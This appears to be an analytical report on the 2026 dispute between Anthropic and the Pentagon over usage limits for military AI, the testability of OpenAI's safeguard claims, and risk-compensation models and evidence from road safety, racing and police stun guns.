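Customers can use the same general language model for planning, translation or targeting, so companies that sell these models rely partly on usage policies to rule out uses they consider unsafe. Anthropic's model Claude had been in military use since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

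In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and accept "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore drop the autonomous weapons exception if models improved.

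Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a later court opinion and gives the Pentagon's reasons for calling Claude a supply-chain risk. Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the risk on 3 March, and three days later an official ordered Claude removed from the department's systems within 180 days. A memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter Claude's guardrails. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation, and he feared that the company might disable its software.

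Accounts conflict over whether Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports in the court record said it had. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had expressed no such concerns to its partners outside routine technical discussions.

The Pentagon may have a legitimate worry even if it never intended to build an autonomous weapon with Claude. A commander cannot safely plan around software whose supplier might object halfway through an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that the exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. He offered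 to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon switched providers.

The government had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation on 27 August, and the judge called the record behind the government's actions "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The rulings concern the government's powers over its suppliers and don't settle how reliable a model must be before it can direct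 a weapon.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon two days after Amodei's refusal. It named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said it would protect these by running its own safety software, keeping its models in the cloud, involving staff with security clearances, and relying on the contract and existing law.

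The contract language is narrower than the red line on weapons. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, the published clause does not prohibit the models from directing it independently. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by rewriting its rules. However, the clause on human control contains no date. Only the next sentence does, where it cites Directive 3000.09 on testing.

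OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. This is convincing for a drone that must fight after losing its data link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected. A cloud-only agreement also does not prevent a model from proposing targets for a person to approve.

Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI announced more precise wording for the surveillance clause. The new wording covers personal data bought from commercial sources, which Amodei had said the government could use to track Americans legally without a warrant. An auditor could now check whether the department had fed purchased location records into the model, although the clause forbids only intentional surveillance.

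The main claims by the two companies differ a good deal in how easily anyone could test them.

| Claim | Possible test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models run only in the cloud | Inspect where the models are installed | Inspectors need access to classified systems |
| OpenAI: its classifiers can help verify that nobody crosses the red lines | Stage forbidden uses and count how many the classifiers miss | OpenAI gives no error rate |
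| OpenAI: cleared staff are "in the loop" | Check what they can see and stop | OpenAI does not specify their powers |
| OpenAI: use in autonomous weapons "cannot happen" | None for so absolute a claim; a test can only find failures | No stated probability of failure |
| OpenAI: more guardrails than any earlier agreement | Compare the contracts | A count does not measure strength |
| Amodei: models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons | Measure errors in realistic trials | Amodei sets no level that would be good enough |
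| Amodei: the exceptions had not slowed adoption | Find a project that they blocked or delayed | The Pentagon would have to disclose it |

Neither company's statements give an error rate for a military task, describe a tested way to abort an action, or provide an audit log that outsiders could examine. Some of this information may exist in classified documents, but the public is asked to accept the safeguards without it. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the company does much of the checking itself.

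OpenAI also advertises its ability to control and update its safety software as a protection, whereas Michael had listed Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails as a danger. Both companies could change their safeguards, but only Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's contract term. The appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of that refusal.

### Blocked uses and eased deployments

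Anthropic's two exceptions coexisted with wide adoption of Claude for well over a year. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, they had never been a barrier to the military's use of Claude, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The exceptions may have made it easier for Anthropic's staff and leaders to accept military work, but these statements do not establish that. From February 2026 the exceptions clearly obstructed deployment, because the Pentagon preferred to remove Claude rather than accept them. It is unknown whether they prevented any autonomous weapon or surveillance programme, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

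OpenAI says its safeguards first delayed its classified work and later became a reason to go ahead with it. The company has not named a use that the safeguards blocked. The delay is some evidence of restraint, but only OpenAI knows how long it lasted and what else delayed the agreement.

The Pentagon does not oppose every limit a supplier might impose. In June 2026 Michael said that AI companies must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was concerned about models with powerful hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. A safeguard that keeps such abilities from an adversary places little burden on the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic's exceptions restricted the Pentagon itself.

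### Safety engineering and its looser substitutes

Khlaaf and West think that what AI companies mean by "safety" is a more basic problem than their usage policies. In established engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a system such as a nuclear plant. Engineers must then show that the system's risk stays within that limit. One common scale has four levels. At the lowest, a safety function may fail in 1 to 10 per cent of the cases where it is needed, and at the highest in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent.

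A safety case is a document that sets out evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, when a safety case should prove that a system meets a target already set. AI companies also promise that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define catastrophe or give a probability, so nobody could say what test result would show that the promise had failed.

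The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers use the word for probing a model for harmful answers, which they then train it to avoid. This can uncover real faults, but it does not show how often the model would misidentify a vehicle in drone video. Khlaaf and West compare general AI tests with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and would not certify a vehicle for every purpose at once.

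Khlaaf and West fear that officials will hear familiar terms, assume that a product meets military standards and approve it too soon. The shift in vocabulary is well documented, but its effect on purchases is less so, because they do not identify an official who was misled or a system that was approved for this reason. Their clearest example of a buyer following the same path is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments. Few details are available about how that unit will test its systems.

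Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This puts them at odds with Arkin and Dear. Comparing the machine with the human process it would replace still matters for assessing total harm. But an average can hide the fact that soldiers' mistakes vary from place to place, whereas a single software fault can recur in every unit that uses the program.

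One reply to Khlaaf and West is that suppliers can lose business over the limits they set, which would be odd if safety language existed only to promote sales. Anthropic gave up its place in the Pentagon's systems to keep two exceptions. When it asked the appeals court in April to suspend its designation as a supply chain risk, the judges accepted that it faced "financial harm" but gave more weight to military needs during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Amodei says the company had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

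These losses are good evidence that Anthropic was serious about its limits. They do not refute Khlaaf and West, who mostly object to how companies evaluate their models, because a company can accept large losses to refuse a use and still describe its tests loosely. Amodei's reason for refusing autonomous weapons is that the models are not reliable enough, which is close to Khlaaf and West's view of such models in war.

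Suppliers' safety claims may also become weaker evidence of restraint over time. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, in her dissent from the September ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the Pentagon drops suppliers whose limits interfere with its plans, the remaining suppliers will tend to be those whose limits barely constrain it.

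## Models in which a safer technology raises total risk

A safeguard that works as promised can still raise total risk if people respond by deploying a more powerful system or using the existing one much more. Formal models show the conditions under which a rational decision-maker would respond enough to raise total risk, but they cannot show that any ministry has done so.

### A single decision-maker

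Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, set out a simple model with only one actor. Trammell had in mind an AI company whose system might cause a catastrophe, but the equations fit anyone who deploys something that might end in disaster. The actor chooses a level of capability, C, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the actor uses it. Other people have already done an amount of safety work, S. The probability of avoiding disaster, which Trammell calls survival, is exp(−C/S), so it falls as capability grows and rises with safety work. Disaster is worth zero to the actor. Survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without the system. The actor therefore chooses C to maximise

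exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

More capability increases the benefit but reduces the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The derivative with respect to C is exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which is zero when C + k = S. If S exceeds k, the best choice is C = S − k. Otherwise the risk from even a small deployment outweighs its benefit, and the actor does not deploy. With C = S − k, the probability of survival is exp(−1 + k/S). If k is positive, this falls as S rises, so more safety work makes disaster more likely.

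The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work S | C, no limit | Survival | C, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

At S = 1 the technology is so dangerous that the actor doesn't use it, so it causes no harm. At S = 2 the actor starts to use it. Doubling the safety work again, to S = 4, halves the danger per unit of capability, so total risk would stay the same if capability, C, doubled. But C triples, from 1 to 3, so total risk rises. Because C + k = S, doubling S also doubles C + k, and since k stays the same, C must more than double.

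Accepting the higher risk is rational for the actor, because its expected value rises from 1.21 at S = 2 to 1.89 at S = 4. The larger benefit outweighs the lower chance of survival. In war, however, many of the people exposed to the danger receive none of the benefit.

The result depends on k. If k is zero, the actor thinks going without the system is as bad as disaster, and the probability of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work others do. If k is negative, safety work raises that probability. A government that expects to be conquered without a new weapon may have a k close to zero, so the perverse effect should be weaker in a desperate war than in peacetime.

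The limit on C matters even more. An actor that has reached the limit cannot respond to further safety work by deploying more, so survival recovers to 0.69 at S = 8. Trammell gives the example of aircraft. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements therefore increased deaths by making flying common. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

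The limit should therefore be compared with current behavior. Heroin is much less widely used than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous, and it causes fewer deaths. Trammell thinks that if heroin were made as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does today.

One reader objected that some uses of AI carry no risk of catastrophe, whereas exp(−C/S) makes every use at least slightly risky. Trammell replied with a different formula, 1 − C²/S, under which the first small steps are almost free of risk. For k = 0, the probability of survival again stays constant, at two-thirds. The result therefore does not depend on the exact curve, though it does require safety work to protect large deployments more than small ones.

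Trammell expects that, in practice, greater risk-taking will usually offset only part of a safeguard's benefit. Many activities are already close to their limit and have little room to grow, and people take time to respond to an improvement, so risk is lower in the meantime. That delay also makes the offset hard to measure, because a safeguard may look successful for years before anyone responds by taking more risk.

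### Safety that people only believe in

In the basic model, the safety work is real and the actor knows how much has been done. When the actor relies on a safety claim, both assumptions can be false. Suppose the actor believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they actually have. It then chooses C = 2S − k, but the true danger still depends on S. With k = 1 and S = 2, it deploys three units instead of one, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22.

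A false safety claim does more damage than a true one. If S is really 1 but the actor believes it is 4, it chooses C = 3. Its survival probability is then 0.05, compared with 0.47 if the claim were true and 1 if it had known the truth and stayed out. Because the actor makes the same choice whether the claim is true or false, a rise in deployment after a safety claim does not show whether the safeguard works.

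Underestimating safety protects people. If S is 4 but the actor believes it is 2, the actor deploys only one unit and survives with probability 0.78. Trammell therefore advises people who want to reduce risk to prefer safety work that looks less effective than it is. Suppliers have a commercial incentive to do the reverse. Compensation is strongest when each improvement looks larger than it is, for example when a supplier doubles its testing and the buyer believes that risk has fallen by three-quarters.

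A commenter on Trammell's post concluded that where people overrate a safeguard, telling them how little it does can reduce risk by itself. On this view, an auditor who publishes a system's real error rate makes people safer without changing the software. But this works only if the overestimate has affected someone's decision. With a limit of 3 and a real S of 4, for example, the actor deploys three units whether it judges the safeguard correctly or thinks it twice as good, so correcting the error would not change what it does.

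### Two rival states

A government also has to consider what its rivals will do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from November 2022, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period it has some chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it can build, which the paper calls full implementation, or a less capable version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, such as an accidental nuclear war. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk. This gives states a reason to wait, but a state that waits may lose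 to its rival first.

Each state loses 1 in a disaster. Without one, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses e, a number between 0 and 1 called enmity in the paper. Even bitter enemies therefore prefer defeat to a shared disaster, but the closer e is to 1, the more risk they will accept to avoid defeat. If neither state ever deploys, each loses something, but less than e.

In the paper's main example, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The leader's less capable version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time it deploys, and enmity is 0.3. The states' behaviour depends on the risk of full deployment:

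- Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys while one is ahead, and both choose the less capable version if the laggard catches up.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys the less capable version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy fully.
- Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy fully.

Solving the model with the paper's settings gives the probability that the race ends in disaster. The last column shows this probability for the paper's high-enmity case, in which e is 0.6.

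| Disaster risk per full deployment | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 8% | 9% | 9% |

When enmity is low, reducing the risk of full deployment from 22 to 16 per cent increases the overall risk from 4 to 17 per cent. Most of the increase comes in two jumps. When the risk of full deployment is just above 17 per cent, the laggard slightly prefers waiting to gambling on its immature technology, but a tiny improvement in safety reverses that preference. The leader then faces a rival that may win or cause a disaster at any moment, so it deploys its own most powerful version to end the race first. The overall risk rises because both states have switched to far more dangerous choices, while each deployment has become only very slightly safer.

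Once both states are deploying fully, further safety progress reduces the overall risk, but a great deal of progress is needed to reverse the increase. Even at 8 per cent per deployment, the overall risk is twice what it was at 22 per cent. The paper therefore suggests that researchers should sometimes hold back a small advance in safety until they can reduce the risk substantially. They might also work on making the less powerful version safer, so that states prefer it. Trammell likewise recommends improving the safety of the moderately capable system that people were going to deploy anyway.

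With high enmity, the same improvement from 22 to 16 per cent reduces the overall risk from 24 to 17 per cent. The two states fear defeat so much that they already deploy fully at 22 per cent, so a safeguard cannot lead them to deploy more. This is the only reason safety gains help more often when enmity is high. Enmity never makes the race safer in this model, and at 22 per cent it multiplies the risk of disaster by six.

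These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for any weapon. The calculation also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available, which real rivals may fail to do. But the main result also holds with more than two states and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. A similar rise and fall appears when even the highest level of knowledge leaves some risk.

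Other models of races lead to compatible conclusions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that share the risk of a disaster, and found that the companies can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. However, danger does not always discourage a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show that when enough companies compete to build human-level AI, they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off.

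Trammell's model and *Safety Not Guaranteed* both treat every disaster as equally bad. The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) considers what happens if later failures are worse, and compares the problem to a climber who uses chalk for a better grip. The chalk prevents a fall from four feet, so she keeps climbing and eventually falls from a height that kills her. Similarly, an army might discover a fault in targeting software during a small trial. If a safeguard hides the fault for a while, the army might discover it only after every brigade depends on the software. The comparison assumes that a failure will eventually happen, so it doesn't hold if the safeguard removes the fault or if people use the extra time to find it.

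### The race experiment of July 2026

People do not necessarily calculate as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

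The player who had gone furthest won a £2 prize, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the proportion of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

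Theory predicts a larger response for this game. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up study in which language models played the game, the most common strategy should be always to play unsafe at 10 per cent, to start unsafe and then copy the opponent at 60 per cent, and to start safe and then copy the opponent at 90 per cent.

The experiment is also a small test of risk compensation if the lower maximum risk is seen as a safeguard. Lowering the maximum from 90 to 60 per cent cuts the danger of each unsafe choice by a third, so unsafe choices would have had to rise by a factor of 1.5, from 56 to 84 per cent, to cancel the gain. They did not rise. Lowering it from 60 to 10 per cent cuts the danger by five-sixths, while unsafe choices grew by only about 15 per cent. For a winner who played unsafe as often as the average player, the risk of a setback would have fallen from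 about 33 to about 6 per cent.

This is evidence against strong compensation, at least in this game. But players could not have fully compensated for the larger improvement, because those who already chose the unsafe option more than half the time could not choose it six times as often. The 10 per cent group was also added later and had a much larger share of players from South Africa than the 60 per cent group, so the groups may have differed in more than the level of risk.

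Fernández Domingos and Han concluded that the state of the race influenced players more than the level of risk did. In one of their analyses, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to take risks, at least when both sides had just played safe.

The finding about position is the weaker of the two. It was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the results do not establish cause and effect.

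*Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts more specifically that a laggard takes risks when it badly wants to avoid defeat and its immature technology has a reasonable chance of success. If the technology is hopeless, the laggard gives up and waits. The experiment did not vary either condition. It gives some support to the view that competition drives adoption regardless of promises about safety, though strangers playing for £2 are in a very different position from defence ministers.

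### Whether fear of accidents is holding military AI back

In both models, people offset a safeguard only where fear of accidents was already limiting what they deployed. A commenter on Trammell's post called this condition "meaningful restraint" and doubted that it applied to AI at the time. The commenter argued that safety work is simply good if developers are already going as fast as they can. Trammell largely agreed, but expected restraint to become more important once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

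Fully autonomous weapons are the most plausible military example of a safer technology raising total risk. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, major powers had refrained from fielding them for fear of horrific mistakes, including civilian deaths and accidental escalation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that partial progress could persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain. Anthropic has similarly refused to let Claude direct them, mainly because current models are unreliable.

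Militaries seem to have shown less of this restraint in adopting other AI, and at the Pentagon adoption far outpaced the Responsible AI programme. Where nobody is waiting for better safeguards, a safeguard that works should reduce harm largely as its designers intend. But an air force can adopt targeting software without hesitation and still limit its strikes because it expects them to kill civilians. A safeguard, or just belief in one, could then lead it to carry out more strikes without affecting when the software entered service.

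The models also assume that the decision-maker suffers in a disaster. This fits an accidental nuclear war much better than a mistaken strike on a village, where the victims have no part in the decision. If a government cares little about those victims, a safeguard does little to make it more willing to use the system. Its voters, allies or officers may care more and oppose the use, depending on how safe they believe the system is. They usually know less about it than the government does, so a false safety claim is more likely to sway them. Neither model includes these groups, so neither can show whether a safety claim would change their minds.

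Trammell suggests improving safety and limiting capability at the same time, so that extra risk-taking doesn't offset the benefit of a safeguard. For example, a ministry could introduce more accurate targeting software while keeping its existing limits on the number of strikes and the kinds of target.

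## Measured risk compensation on the road and in policing

Road-safety researchers have argued about risk compensation for fifty years. Unlike researchers on military AI, they can count deaths before and after a safeguard is introduced and compare places that adopted it at different times. Their results give a rough idea of how much of a safeguard's benefit people offset by taking more risks.

### Car-safety rules and seat-belt laws

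In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In a 1975 study, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without these rules. He worked out how road deaths before the rules had varied with income, speed, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, used that pattern to project deaths for the years after, and compared the projection with the actual deaths.

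Peltzman found no overall benefit. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), deaths inside cars had fallen, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen. He tentatively suggested that drivers who were less likely to die in a crash drove more "intensely". If so, drivers had reached the break-even point, where added risk-taking cancels out the safety gain.

This result depended heavily on the projection. Robertson (1977) rejected it in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, arguing that Peltzman had lumped together different kinds of death and used unsuitable proxies for what he could not measure. When Robertson corrected the model, for instance by accounting for whether cars or motorcycles were involved, he found that the rules had reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile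 safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Peltzman later called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He added that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute the size of the response.

Seat-belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them in different years. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), collected figures on belt use and road deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997. They separately examined deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who wear no seat belt, so the laws could affect them only by changing how other people drive.

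In the simplest comparison, states with more seat-belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. This could reflect risk compensation, or people buckling up more where driving is dangerous. To separate the two, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use caused by seat-belt laws. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

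A small effect can exist even when a result is not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the main estimate implies that additional deaths outside cars would cancel about 13 per cent of the lives saved inside them. At the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, they would cancel roughly 40 per cent. There may therefore have been modest compensation, but it was very unlikely to have been complete.

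Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, the laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent. The main estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars, but some alternative calculations did show one, including several that gave more weight to populous states, so the question is not fully settled.

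The seat-belt studies also show that an advertised safety figure can be far from the real one. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. That is between about a quarter and a little over half of the federal government's figure of 5,536, even though they found no significant compensation.

Studies based on crash tests or police reports typically find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole populations find about 10 per cent. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, attribute such gaps largely to crash data, though they acknowledge that the two groups of studies do not measure quite the same thing. Police reports include only people who crashed, so they leave out careful drivers who wore a belt and never needed it,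 and they cannot show whether wearing a belt made a crash more likely.

A test of targeting software on recordings of past strikes would have the same weakness. It could show how the software would have handled them, but not which new strikes commanders would order once they had the software.

### Racing drivers

NASCAR, the American stock-car series, is a good place to look for strong risk compensation because driving faster may win a driver the race, rather than just save a few minutes as it does on an ordinary road. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out that the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, and nobody can take off a safety harness during a race.

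Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and found that drivers took more risks and had more accidents as their cars became safer. Total injuries still fell, according to Jayski's *Study* (2007), because the riskier driving offset only part of the added protection, even though the drivers had a great deal to gain from recklessness.

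In *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010), Pope and Tollison examined a later rule that made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. Serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose. They also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews, who had no such protection. The restraint protected the drivers, who chose how fast to go, but put others in more danger. This finding doesn't show that total harm rose, because a greater risk to bystanders doesn't establish how many were injured.

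### Driver assistance

Newer cars have systems that brake automatically or warn a driver who drifts out of the lane. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied all vehicles registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed. Carmakers often introduced these systems on the expensive version of a model first, so the researchers could compare nearly identical cars with and without them.

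The systems reduced a driver's risk of any accident by 11 to 14 per cent, and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. The effect on fatal collisions between vehicles was small and uncertain. These figures come from real accidents, so they include the effect of any riskier driving. They show that compensation was incomplete but don't measure its size.

Earlier devices did less well. Maheshri and Winston cite a 2006 study they wrote with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. Research by American insurers' safety institutes, reported by Automotive Fleet, examined partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars, which helps with steering, speed and distance, and found no additional safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking.

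One plausible reason is that emergency braking activates after the driver has made a mistake, while partial automation gives the driver less to do. A weapon's automatic pause when civilians appear resembles emergency braking. Software that proposes targets is closer to partial automation, and its safety depends more on what the user does with the time and attention it frees.

### Hedlund's four conditions

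Individuals can react strongly to a safeguard even when national statistics show little change. In a Dutch experiment described in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, people who normally refused to use seat belts wore them at the researchers' request. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later than they had without belts.

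Hedlund, the injury-prevention specialist, identified four conditions that make compensation more likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. The Dutch drivers almost certainly noticed the belt because they normally refused to wear one, whereas someone who has worn one for years may not think about it. Racing drivers have an exceptionally strong motive. The same conditions can be applied to three people involved in a military strike.

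| Condition | Minister | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the safeguard | Hears the safety claim in a briefing, but may never see the test results | Sees a lower estimate of civilian deaths for each strike | Sees a confidence score, but perhaps not a limit built into the software |
| Is affected by it | Expects less criticism after a strike | Can approve strikes that the old estimate would have ruled out | Feels less need to check each proposal |
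| Has a motive to change | Strong if a strike promises a quick success in a crisis | Strong if superiors count the targets hit | Strong if proposals arrive faster than one person can check them |
| Is free to change | Considerable freedom, within limits set by law, legislators and allies | Limited by orders and rules of engagement | Cannot order strikes, but can spend less time on each proposal |

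Risk compensation would differ by role. An operator who checks less carefully increases the harm per strike, a commander who approves more targets increases the number of strikes, and a minister may begin a campaign that would not otherwise have happened.

The effects of these responses multiply. Suppose a safeguard halves the harm per strike, so the responses would have to double harm to reach the break-even point. Careless checking adds 20 per cent to the harm per strike, the commander orders 40 per cent more strikes, and the minister's new campaigns add another 30 per cent. Each response alone is far below the break-even point, but together they leave total harm about 9 per cent higher than before the safeguard (0.5 × 1.2 × 1.4 × 1.3 ≈ 1.09). The numbers are invented, but they show why a study of operators alone could miss most of the compensation.

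The fourth condition is the easiest for a government to control. The government can limit commanders' strikes and require operators to spend a minimum time on each proposal, but these limits do not bind the minister who can change them.

### Police stun guns

Police stun guns are the closest well-measured case involving force, because supporters present them as a less harmful alternative to other weapons. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues tested them in a randomised trial with the City of London police, reported in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (2019). Between June 2016 and June 2017, they randomly assigned an officer with a Taser, a brand of stun gun, to 400 frontline shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without a Taser. The shifts included 5,981 incidents.

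Officers carrying a Taser used force 48 per cent more often than officers on the comparison shifts. Colleagues on the same shifts without Tasers used force 19 per cent more often, and the overall increase was 23 per cent. "Force" here covers everything from handcuffing to irritant spray. Officers drew the Taser only nine times and fired it twice, according to the University of Cambridge, so most of the increase came from other kinds of force.

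The trial recorded six assaults on officers during Taser shifts and three during the others. The researchers consider this doubling significant, but if nine assaults fell at random across two equal groups of shifts, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The Police Federation, which represents officers, objected in PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* that the force is small and unusual, with fewer than 700 officers. This is a fair reason not to assume that a 48 per cent increase would occur elsewhere, but it does not explain the difference between randomly chosen shifts within the same force.

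Injuries to suspects did not rise, and complaints fell. If injuries stayed level while force rose by 23 per cent, the number of injuries per use of force fell by almost a fifth. That may be because many of the additional uses were mild. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the number of uses as a measure of harm. The trial compared having a stun gun with not having one, so it does not show whether stun guns reduce injuries where police use them in place of firearms.

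Risk compensation may not have caused the increase in force. Ariel, the lead researcher, thought that seeing the weapon made suspects more aggressive, which psychologists call the "weapons effect", and that officers then responded more forcefully. The fall in complaints fits that explanation, but the trial could not show why officers acted as they did. Some may have confronted people more readily because they had a Taser to fall back on.

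The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers are overconfident, better information about the device's limits might help. If suspects are reacting to the sight of the device, police could hide it, as Ariel recommends. Similarly, a weapon that its owner considers restrained could provoke an opponent who sees only a new weapon, leading to escalation even if the owner is not overconfident.

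### Partial, complete and more than complete

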